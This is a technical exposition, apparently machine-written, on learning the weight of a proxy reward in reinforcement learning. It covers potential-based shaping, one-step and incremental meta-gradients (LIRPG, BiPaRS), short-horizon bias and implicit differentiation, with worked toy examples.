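# Learning the Weight on a Proxy Reward from True Task Returns

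## Proxy rewards, true returns and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The quantity to maximise is the average return of the policy:

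$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Policy-gradient methods climb $J$ directly. They run the current policy, work out for each step the discounted reward $G_t$ that followed it, and update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Actions that came before high returns become more likely.

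This works poorly when reward is rare. Suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten cells from a goal. The true reward $r$, which defines the task, is 1 for entering the goal (which ends the episode) and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy wanders, and in any episode that never reaches the goal, every $G_t$ is zero, so the update is zero too. Designers therefore often add a proxy reward $f$ that is frequent, easy to compute and expected to help. For example, $f$ could be 1 for each step that brings the agent nearer to the goal and 0 for any other step. The agent then trains on the shaped reward $r+zf$, where $z$ is the shaping weight, although the aim is still to maximize only the true return.

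The weight $z$ is hard to choose. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the whole update comes from $zf$, so the length of a plain gradient step is proportional to $z$, and at $z=0.0001$ the policy hardly moves. If $z$ is too large, the agent does better by repeatedly stepping back from the goal and forward again, collecting $z$ every second step, than by finishing. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no time limit, pacing forever from the cell next to the goal is worth $z\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $49.7z$, compared with $1+z$ for entering the goal. Pacing is therefore better once $z$ exceeds about 0.0205. At $z=0.03$, the optimal policy for the shaped reward never enters the goal and has a true return of zero, although at $z=0.02$ it still walks straight there.

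So the same proxy is harmless at one weight and misleading at a weight 1.5 times as large. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines a proxy as misspecified when an optimal policy for the true reward plus the proxy may not be optimal for the true reward alone. One of its test grids gives a reward of 100 at the goal and 50 for each entry into the central cell, so two visits to the centre give as much reward as reaching the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the classic real case, a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded progress towards a destination. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward.

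An experiment in Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) shows how narrow the useful range can be. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored one point for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each one, they measured the thirst penalty, which is how much lower a hungry agent's reward was when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that outscored the best one that ignored thirst had a positive thirst penalty, but the score peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but rewarded that state so highly that the agent didn't eat often enough.

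### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

One response is to restrict the proxy so that no weight can be dangerous. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to proxies that lacked a particular form, the discounted change in some function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of $F$ telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero at every terminal state and bounded elsewhere, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it. In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal. An agent that starts ten cells away collects a discounted total of 10 from shaping whether it walks straight in or paces forever, so only the true reward separates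 the two behaviours. As Bahrpeyma points out, a single lap of pacing can still earn a positive shaping reward; only the total is the same for every policy. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a constant gives another potential, so the designer can scale it without changing the optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

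That guarantee concerns which policy is optimal and doesn't imply that the agent learns it any faster. For policy gradients, Gupta and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With zero potential at the end of the episode, shaping changes each $G_t$ by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends on the state but not on the action. Multiplying this by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ and averaging over the actions available in that state gives zero, because the action probabilities always sum to one. A corridor agent that almost never reaches the goal has a tiny expected gradient, and adding the potential doesn't change it.

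The variance of the estimates around that average does change. The term $-\Phi(s_t)$ acts as a baseline, a state-dependent amount subtracted from the return, and may lower or raise the variance depending on how it varies with the true return. In a one-step problem with a single state, a positive potential raises the variance if it is more than twice the reward of every action. A designer who sets the potential too high can therefore make learning noisier, even though the guarantee still holds.

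A parallel result holds for Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state instead of adjusting a policy directly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts from different initial values. Shaping can still speed up learning, because good initial values can. But Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to arbitrary ways of picking actions, and cites deep-learning experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although the constant has no effect in the idealised theory.

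Restricting the potential to functions of state also makes it hard to use advice about actions, such as "push left when the pole leans left", and much human advice is of this kind. The obvious extension to actions fails. Suppose the designer gives a bonus $b$ for agreeing with a good policy and uses that bonus as the potential. As Gupta and colleagues observe, an agent that agrees on two successive steps receives $\gamma b-b$, a small penalty for doing the right thing. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has instead relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards that can change the optimal policy. Those rewards need a weight, which a person or an algorithm has to set.

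### The weight as an unknown

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep an arbitrary proxy and treat its weight as a function $z_\phi(s,a)$ with parameters $\phi$ to learn. Written with discounted returns, their problem is

$$\max_\phi\; J\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+z_\phi(s_t,a_t)\,f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

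The inner level, on the right, trains the policy on the shaped reward with the weight held fixed. The outer level changes the weight to raise the resulting policy's true return. Because $J$ doesn't include the proxy, a policy that accumulates proxy reward without doing the task scores nothing at the outer level.

If the inner level really finds the maximum, though, setting $z$ to zero everywhere gives the best possible true return. Gupta and colleagues point out this trivial solution, in which the agent always ignores the proxy. In the corridor, every weight from 0 to about 0.02 gives the same best return. A useful proxy improves the true return only because real learners stop short of the maximum, since they have finite data, explore poorly and follow biased gradients. Gupta and colleagues therefore define the inner level as whatever policy a given learning algorithm converges to, rather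 than the exact maximum. They also learn the discount factor used in training and subtract a penalty proportional to it from the outer objective. An agent that discounts heavily can perform well only if its reward gives prompt, informative feedback, so the penalty favours rewards of that kind.

Another design choice is how much the outer level can vary the weight. A single number $z$ is the easiest to estimate and interpret, but it applies the same weight everywhere, even if the proxy is helpful in some states and misleading in others. A separate weight $z(s,a)$ for each state and action can keep the proxy where it helps and cancel it where it misleads. Wherever $f$ is non-zero, a suitable $z(s,a)$ can make the added reward $zf$ take any value, but it can add nothing where $f$ is zero.

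Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, drop the hand-made proxy and learn the whole added reward, called an intrinsic reward, as a neural network. Gupta and colleagues use an intermediate form in their experiments, adding a learned term to separately weighted copies of the true reward and the proxy. This form makes the result harder to interpret because the learned term can offset the proxy, so the coefficient on $f$ may stay high even when the proxy in effect no longer contributes to the reward.

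### Rewards for bounded agents

Singh and colleagues posed the two-level problem in 2009, before it was used to weight proxies, as a question about evolution. They defined the optimal reward as the reward function that leads a given agent to the highest expected lifetime fitness, for some measure of fitness and range of environments. The optimal reward depends on the agent as well as the task, and it need not resemble fitness.

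Their second experiment shows this in an extreme case of sparse returns. Food came in boxes, but there was none during the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so fitness stayed at zero whatever the agent did. The best reward in their search was higher for half-open boxes than for the agent's usual hungry state. With this reward, the agent learned to open boxes before they held any food, and it fed at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best purely fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, places intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour relates to success.

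Both 2009 experiments found their rewards by exhaustive search, which is impractical for a reward with many parameters. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with gradient ascent. At each step their agent plans $d$ moves ahead in a model of the environment, rather than learning a policy. It scores each action by the predicted reward and gives higher-scoring actions higher probability. These probabilities are differentiable almost everywhere with respect to the reward parameters, so the chain rule splits the gradient of the designer's return into two factors. The first is how the return changes with the action probabilities, which is an ordinary policy gradient. The second is how those probabilities change with the reward parameters, which can be computed by a recursion much like the planning. They proved that, with a fixed model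 and suitably shrinking step sizes, the reward parameters converge to stable points, which are typically local optima of the designer's return.

They tested the method on an agent foraging for worms in a small maze of three corridors. A planner that looked six moves ahead could always foresee the next worm, and changing its reward did not improve its return. Planners with shorter horizons did worse on the true reward, but they approached the same optimal return once the method could adjust a separate reward for each observation and action. This is probably the clearest evidence for the framework's central idea that a changed reward can compensate for a limit in the agent. Even a proxy that misleads by changing the optimal policy may therefore help an agent that would never have found the original one. Zheng and colleagues later extended the gradient to agents that learn, where it is computed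 through a policy update instead of a planning recursion.

### What reliable down-weighting would look like

Hu and colleagues aim to exploit the helpful part of a given proxy as far as possible and ignore the rest. Testing whether a method does this requires both good and bad proxies. The weight should stay high on a useful proxy and fall towards zero or change sign on a misleading one. A change of sign can be the better outcome. If $f$ rewards every step away from the goal, a modest negative weight turns that reward into a penalty for retreating, and the agent can't gain from it by pacing back and forth. A method that pushed every weight to zero would pass any test made only of bad proxies, but it would leave the agent with only the true reward, whose rarity was the reason for using a proxy.

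An evaluation should track the weight as well as the true return, because an agent can sometimes learn a task despite a bad proxy, in which case a good final score is little evidence that the outer level works. Averages over runs can also mislead. In a task where success gives a reward of 1, a mean of 0.9 could come from ten fairly good runs, or from nine perfect runs and one stuck in a loop. That difference matters to someone with the budget to train only once, so the correction has to appear consistently across random seeds.

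The change in weight also has to come early enough. Suppose the corridor agent starts with $z=0.03$ and the outer level reacts slowly. Once the policy settles into pacing in front of the goal, every episode has a true return of zero. A slightly smaller weight produces a slightly different policy whose true return is also zero, so the outer level gets no signal to lower the weight. The weight therefore has to come down while the agent still occasionally reaches the goal by chance.

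## How a one-step meta-gradient moves the weight

A one-step meta-gradient estimates, while the policy is still learning, whether slightly more or less proxy reward would raise the policy's true return. It is computed from the next policy update alone, by multiplying the derivative of the updated policy's parameters with respect to the weight by the derivative of the true return with respect to those parameters. Of the alternatives to training a fresh policy to the end for each candidate weight, this takes the least computation. Full training for every candidate would multiply the training computation by the number of candidates.

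### The derivative of one update

Let the weight be a single number $z$. Write $J_f(\theta)$ for the expected discounted sum of proxy rewards, $g_r(\theta)=\nabla J(\theta)$ for the gradient of the true return, and $g_f(\theta)=\nabla J_f(\theta)$ for the proxy's own policy gradient. The expected return on the shaped reward is $J+zJ_f$, so one gradient step takes the policy to

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\big[g_r(\theta)+z\,g_f(\theta)\big].$$

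Now hold the starting point $\theta$ fixed and vary $z$. Only the last term contains it, so

$$\frac{d\theta'}{dz}=\alpha\,g_f(\theta).$$

A slightly larger weight moves the new parameters slightly further along the proxy's gradient. By the chain rule, the true return of the new policy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dz}=\alpha\;g_r(\theta')\cdot g_f(\theta),$$

and the outer level takes a step of size $\beta$ in that direction, $z\leftarrow z+\beta\,dJ(\theta')/dz$.

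The dot is an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. So the weight rises if learning to collect more proxy reward would also raise the true return, and falls if it would lower the true return. The update depends on the gradients, not on a direct comparison of the rewards. A proxy can therefore gain weight even if it rewards something the task doesn't value at all, as long as the parameter changes that increase the proxy reward also increase the true return.

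For small $\alpha$, the true return after the update is approximately

$$J(\theta')\approx J(\theta)+\alpha\,\lVert g_r(\theta)\rVert^2+\alpha z\;g_r(\theta)\cdot g_f(\theta),$$

which is a straight line in $z$. Its slope is the same at every weight, so there is no "correct" $z$ at which the outer level comes to rest. The weight keeps drifting upwards for as long as the gradients agree, and it stops when the policy has changed enough that they no longer do, or when one of them has shrunk to nothing. A large weight does bring in a second-order effect. The step may overshoot, so that $g_r(\theta')$ opposes a proxy gradient that $g_r(\theta)$ had agreed with. This is a reason to evaluate the true gradient at $\theta'$, as the exact derivative requires.

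The formula also shows that this method does not help with potential-based shaping. A potential-based proxy has an expected policy gradient of zero, so with exact gradients the meta-gradient on its weight is also zero for any potential.

In practice, the inner level usually uses an optimiser such as RMSProp or Adam rather than a plain gradient step. These optimisers rescale each parameter's gradient by a running average of its past size, so $d\theta'/dz$ is the proxy gradient multiplied by the derivative of the optimiser's output with respect to its input. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) differentiated through RMSProp to tune settings such as the discount factor during training. *MetaOPD* (2026) does the same for weights on individual tokens when one language model trains on another's predictions. It differentiates through the actual optimiser state,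 including the updated running averages and the factor that clips large gradients. With momentum, however, each gradient also affects many later steps, and a one-step derivative includes only its effect on the current step.

### A worked example with two actions

A task with one state and two actions is small enough to calculate by hand. The figures below come from calculations with exact expectations, not from a published experiment. A real agent would have to estimate both gradients from sampled episodes.

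The policy picks action A with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action B otherwise. A earns a true reward of 0.1 on average and B earns none. The proxy pays 1 for B and nothing for A, so it is purely harmful, and B is the better action under the shaped reward whenever $z$ exceeds 0.1. The expected returns are $J=0.1p$ and $J_f=1-p$. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, the gradients are

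$$g_r=0.1\,p(1-p),\qquad g_f=-p(1-p).$$

Start at $\theta=0$, so that $p=0.5$, with $\alpha=1$ and $z=1$. Then $g_r=0.025$ and $g_f=-0.25$, and the policy update gives $\theta'=0+0.025-0.25=-0.225$. The new policy picks A with probability 0.444, and its true gradient is $0.1\times0.444\times0.556\approx0.0247$. The meta-gradient is

$$1\times0.0247\times(-0.25)\approx-0.0062.$$

The meta-gradient has the right sign but is too small. With an outer step size of $\beta=1$, the first update lowers the weight only from 1 to 0.994, while the probability of the good action, A, drops from 0.5 to 0.444. After 15 updates, the policy picks A less than 10% of the time, and the weight is still about 0.956.

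From there the correction slows further. At $p=0.01$, with $z$ back at 1 for comparison, the meta-gradient is about $-0.0000097$, about 635 times smaller than at the start. The ordinary policy gradient shrinks only about 25-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0099 times the difference in reward. The meta-gradient is a product of two policy gradients, so it shrinks by roughly the square of that factor.

For small steps, the race between policy and weight has an exact solution. Dividing the change in $z$ by the change in $p$ gives $(z-0.1)\,dz=0.1\beta\,dp$, so the quantity

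$$(z-0.1)^2-0.2\,\beta\,p$$

stays constant throughout training. To get from $z=1$ down to the break-even weight of 0.1 before $p$ reaches zero, the outer step size has to exceed $4.05/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability of A. From $p_0=0.5$ that means $\beta>8.1$. With $\beta=1$ the weight never gets there. It levels off at about 0.94, and the agent ends up choosing B every time. With $\beta=10$ the good action falls to a probability of 0.095 and then recovers, and the weight carries on past zero to about $-1.25$, so the proxy ends up as a penalty for B. An agent that starts at $p_0=0.01$ would need $\beta>405$.

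A method can have the correct derivative at every step and still fail because the weight doesn't come down in time. Whether it does depends on the ratio of the two step sizes and on where the policy starts. The final weight is an imperfect measure of the proxy's quality, because it also depends on how long the two gradients stayed large enough to move it.

The meta-gradient is just as small at $p=0.99$, where the agent has nearly solved the task. *Action Shaping* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the learned quantity is the amplitude of an offset added to the policy's output. The gradient on the amplitude is again an inner product, between the offset and the direction in which the estimated value of the action increases. This gradient shrinks as the underlying policy approaches the optimum, which explains why the amplitude stops rising. The weight may therefore stop moving either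 because the agent has succeeded or because it is stuck, and only the true return can distinguish the two cases.

The squaring carries over to tasks with many states. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out the one-step gradient for a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action. Applied to a fixed proxy with weight $z$, that result says that the meta-gradient is approximately proportional to

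$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)^2\,A_r(s,a)\,A_f(s,a).$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more true return that action brings than the policy's average in that state, and $A_f(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the proxy. Each state-action pair pushes the weight up if the two advantages have the same sign and down if their signs differ. An action that the policy takes a tenth as often has a hundredth of the effect, so a proxy that misleads only in rarely visited states can keep a high weight. Sharing neural network parameters between states reduces this problem, because evidence from one state can then change the weight in another.

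### LIRPG: the same step for a learned reward

Zheng and colleagues apply this derivative to an entire reward function in their algorithm LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"). The agent trains on $r+\lambda\,r^{\text{in}}_\phi$, where $r^{\text{in}}_\phi(s,a)$ is a neural network with parameters $\phi$ and $\lambda$ is a fixed mixing coefficient. Each iteration goes as follows.

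1. Run the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and record a trajectory.
2. Update the policy to $\theta'$ with an ordinary policy-gradient step on the mixed reward.
3. Estimate the gradient of the true return at $\theta'$.
4. Compute how $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$.
5. Multiply the two and move $\phi$ a step of size $\beta$ in the resulting direction.

Step 4 is simple because the return in the policy update is a sum of rewards, and the intrinsic ones are explicit functions of $\phi$. Every other term drops out of the derivative, which leaves

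$$\nabla_\phi\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_t\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\phi r^{\text{in}}_\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}.$$

We can regroup the product in step 5 by action. For each action $a_t$ in the trajectory, let $c_t$ be the inner product of the true gradient at $\theta'$ with $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. $c_t$ is positive if making that action more likely would raise the true return. The algorithm raises the intrinsic reward at step $i$ in proportion to the discounted sum of $c_t$ over the actions up to and including step $i$. So it rewards states and actions that tend to follow good decisions and penalises those that tend to follow bad ones. A hand-made proxy with a learned weight follows the same rule, except that the proxy's value at step $i$ multiplies the change.

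Step 3 ought to use new episodes from the updated policy, which would double the amount of interaction with the environment. LIRPG instead reuses the trajectory from step 1 and corrects for the mismatch by importance sampling:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J\approx\sum_t G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $G_t$ is the true return from step $t$ onwards. If the update raised an action's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, that action now counts 1.25 times. The correction is partial. It adjusts for the action at step $t$ but not for the states that the new policy would have reached, nor for the later actions that contributed to $G_t$. After a small update these errors should be small.

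Reusing the same random episodes for both factors of the inner product also correlates their errors, which importance sampling doesn't correct. In the two-action example, if each batch contains a single action and the agent subtracts no baseline, one factor is always zero, because action A earns no proxy reward and action B earns no true reward. The estimated meta-gradient is therefore zero in every batch, although its true value is $-0.0062$. The bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, so it matters most when batches contain few independent episodes.

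Xu and colleagues build their method on the opposite principle, which they call online cross-validation. They update the policy on one sample of experience and score it on a later, independent one. For efficiency, their large-scale version can use a trajectory for both. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses separate data for updating and scoring. It learns a coefficient in the policy's loss function from a fixed dataset, so it can draw separate minibatches without new interaction.

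LIRPG still has a hand-set weight, $\lambda$. The intrinsic network's output lies between −1 and 1, so $\lambda$ is the largest intrinsic reward the agent can receive on any step. Zheng and colleagues searched six values of $\lambda$ between 0.003 and 0.05 for each Atari game. For simulated robots, they fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and multiplied the true reward by 0.01. The outer level learns where to put the intrinsic reward and which sign to give it, but a person still sets how large it can be relative to the true reward.

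### Three estimators for a state-dependent weight

Hu and colleagues call their framework for learning the weight function $z_\phi(s,a)$ BiPaRS, for "bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping". It rests on a theorem that looks like the usual policy gradient with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected true return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The difficulty is that an ordinary policy network doesn't contain $\phi$ anywhere. The weight affects the policy only through training, and Hu and colleagues offer three ways to approximate that effect.

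**Explicit mapping** gives the policy network the weight $z_\phi(s)$ as an input alongside the state, so ordinary differentiation shows how its action probabilities change with the weight. This takes only on the order of $m$ operations per sample, where $m$ is the number of parameters in the weight function. But it leaves out the effect of the weight on learning. It measures how the current network's action probabilities change with its input, which is the right quantity only if the network has already learned how a policy trained under a different weight would behave.

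Explicit mapping can get the sign of the derivative wrong when that condition fails. In the two-action example with $z=0.05$ and a policy $p=\sigma(\theta+wz)$, where $w$ starts at zero, the true reward for A outweighs the weighted proxy for B. Training therefore moves the policy towards A, partly by making $w$ positive. The network now picks A more often when its weight input is larger, so explicit mapping estimates that a larger weight would raise the true return. The exact one-step derivative is negative, because the proxy rewards only the wrong action. The error arises because the weight input is constant here, so it acts as another bias term and the true reward's effect is attributed to it. Weights that vary between states or over the course of training may let the network learn the real dependence.

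**Meta-gradient learning** is the one-step derivative from the start of this section, with a weight function in place of a single number. It treats the old parameters $\theta$ as a constant and differentiates only the latest update:

$$\nabla_\phi\theta'\approx\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,d_i^{\top},\qquad d_i=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,f_{i,k}\,\nabla_\phi z_{i,k}.$$

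Here $f_{i,k}$ and $z_{i,k}$ are the proxy reward and its weight $k$ steps after sample $i$, so $d_i$ is the rate at which the shaped return from that sample changes with $\phi$. The matrix $\nabla_\phi\theta'$ has one row for each of the policy's $n$ parameters and one column for each of the $m$ weight parameters, so computing it directly from $N$ samples takes on the order of $Nnm$ operations. Hu and colleagues avoid the matrix by changing the order of multiplication. They multiply each policy term by the true gradient, which gives a single number, and then scale $d_i$ by that number. This takes on the order of $N(n+m)$ operations. With 1,000 samples and 10,000 parameters in each network, that is 20 million operations instead of 100 billion. The method does not account for the effect of earlier weights on $\theta$.

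**Incremental meta-gradient learning** puts that history back. It carries along a running estimate $h$ of how the current policy parameters depend on $\phi$, starting from zero, and updates it at every round:

$$h'=\Big(I+\alpha\sum_{i}\tilde Q(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)h+\alpha\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,\nabla_\phi\tilde Q(s_i,a_i)^{\top}.$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the return on the shaped reward. The last term is the one-step derivative again. The term before it carries forward the effect of past weights, adjusted for how a different $\theta$ would have changed the latest update. It contains a matrix of second derivatives, and Hu and colleagues put the computation at the order of $Nn^3$. They suggest approximating the matrix, using a small policy network, or leaving out the second-order term. When $z is a single number, however, $h$ is a vector,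 and automatic differentiation can multiply it by the second-derivative matrix with a few times the computation of an ordinary gradient. The heavy computation comes from using a large policy together with a weight function that has many parameters.

The recursion is also exact only if $\phi$ has had its present value since the start of training, but the outer level changes $\phi$ every round. Xu and colleagues use a similar running estimate and drop the second-order term. To allow for changing settings, they multiply the old estimate by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new term, so that old effects fade. Setting $\mu=0$ gives the one-step method, which they call greedy and say "may often be sufficient".

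All three versions of BiPaRS collect fresh experience for the outer step. The agent first acts and learns on the shaped reward, then runs its updated policy in the original task and uses the true rewards from that run to update $\phi$. This removes the correlation present in LIRPG, but each round needs a second set of episodes.

### What one step leaves out

A one-step meta-gradient credits the weight with its effect on the very next policy and nothing after that. This can fail in either direction.

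Suppose three actions, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy reward is 1 for B and 0 for the others. An untrained policy picks C 90% of the time, B 9% and A 1%. Moving towards B improves this policy, so for small steps the meta-gradient is positive, at about $0.0073\alpha$ if each action has its own parameter, and the weight rises. If the weight passes 0.5 during this phase, B becomes the best action under the shaped reward and the policy settles there, at half the attainable return. By then the policy picks A and C with small probabilities $a$ and $c$, and the meta-gradient is approximately $\alpha(c^2-a^2)$. The outer level therefore keeps raising the weight as long as C is more likely than A. Although each step improved the true return, the weight now keeps the agent from settling on A, the optimal action.

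In the opposite case, a useful proxy lowers the true return at first. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 0.1 immediately or pick up the key to a door worth 1. With the key, it currently opens the door only 5% of the time, so picking up the key has an expected return of 0.05, less than the immediate reward. A proxy that rewards picking up the key therefore conflicts with the true gradient, and the outer level lowers the proxy's weight. But an agent that kept collecting keys would have many more chances to learn to open the door. Once it succeeded more than 10% of the time, both gradients would favor picking up the key.

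The same bias has been studied more closely in methods that tune a neural network's learning rate by looking a few updates ahead, which Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Cutting the rate damps the random jitter in the steepest directions, which lowers the loss at once, but it also slows progress in the shallow directions, where most of the long-run gain lies. Even with a look-ahead of 100 updates, the learning rates these methods produced were too small by several orders of magnitude. In the paper's model problem, the effect disappears if the gradients are free of noise or if all directions are equally steep, but neither is true of most reinforcement learning. The experiments did not involve proxy rewards, but when true rewards are rare, the proxy supplies almost the whole update and $z$ acts much like a learning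 rate, so a similar bias towards small weights seems likely.

The obvious remedy is to look more than one update ahead. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing so with an agent that played Snake on a 12×12 grid, where the highest possible return is 143. A meta-gradient tuned the agent's discount factor and three other training settings. At each step, the method ran $n$ trial updates, differentiated through all of them, and then kept only the first. The paper also tested a weighted mix of the one-step, two-step and three-step estimates.

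| Updates looked ahead | Final return (standard deviation over 3 seeds) | Spread of the meta-gradient, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| Mix of 1 to 3 | 115 (2) | 1.7 |

The gap between the one-step and three-step runs is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the one-step runs varied so much. The rise in spread is much clearer. In a simpler prediction task, Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients at every update to remove most of the noise, and a longer look-ahead then gave faster convergence and better results. So a longer look-ahead does contain better information, but noise may hide it in a single estimate.

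Differentiating through more updates also introduces an error that the one-step method doesn't have. After the first update, the weight affects the policy, which affects which episodes the agent collects next. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that most algorithms differentiate through later updates as if those episodes were fixed. The missing term, called the sampling correction, accounts for the weight's effect on the data. It is zero for a single update from a fixed starting point, but from the second update onwards it can be the most important part of the meta-gradient.

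The key and the door show why. The proxy helps because more episodes reach the door. If the recorded episodes are held fixed and the two decisions have separate parameters, a higher weight on the key doesn't change what the agent learns at the door. The incremental version of BiPaRS has no sampling correction, so it would miss this benefit no matter how long its memory was. When Vuorio and colleagues added the correction, training converged to better solutions, but the estimates became noisier, and the noise grew with the number of episodes in each inner batch. None of the estimators they compared over long horizons was good enough to train complex meta-parameters.

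In a later paper, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) call LIRPG's objective myopic because it scores the reward function by the return of an episode. They replace this with the lifetime return, the total true reward from the start of an agent's training to the end. Differentiating through a lifetime of thousands of updates is infeasible, so they differentiate through only a fixed number of updates and train a second network to predict the true reward still to come. An intrinsic reward that sends the agent to unexplored places can then get credit for a goal found many episodes later. However, the reward function has to learn over many lifetimes, each starting from a new random policy, so the method suits a designer who will train many agents on related tasks better than one who has only a single run.

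## Gradients through a fully trained policy, and what the convergence theorems promise

Scoring a reward by an agent's whole lifetime requires running many lifetimes. It takes less computation to look only at the policy that training ends with and measure how that policy depends on the weight. In the three-action task, A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for B. The one-step method's outer level mistakenly kept raising the weight in this task, and measuring how the final policy depends on the weight is enough to correct that.

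Suppose instead that the inner level trains to completion at each weight. Suppose also that it maximises the shaped reward plus $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The finished policy then picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp((r+zf)/\tau)$, so a higher temperature $\tau$ leaves it more random. Differentiating its true return gives

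$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=-\frac{p_B\,(p_A-p_C)}{2\tau},$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the three probabilities. A and C earn no proxy reward and A has the higher true reward, so $p_A$ exceeds $p_C$ in every finished policy. The derivative is therefore negative at every weight, however the policy started out.

### The implicit gradient

Implicit differentiation can estimate such a derivative from only one trained policy, whereas the obvious method is to train two policies at slightly different weights and compare them. Gupta and colleagues use implicit differentiation in their algorithm BARFI ("behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization").

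Let $\Delta(\theta,\phi)$ be the expected inner-level update at policy parameters $\theta$ and reward parameters $\phi$. Training has converged when this update is zero:

$$\Delta\big(\theta^*(\phi),\phi\big)=0.$$

The equation holds for every $\phi$, so its left side doesn't change as $\phi$ changes, and its total derivative is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0.$$

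Write $A=\partial\Delta/\partial\phi$ for the push that a change in the reward gives the policy, and $M=-\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$ for the pull that brings the policy back when something displaces it. If $M$ is invertible, the resting point moves by $d\theta^*/d\phi=M^{-1}A$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=g_r(\theta^*)^{\top}M^{-1}A.$$

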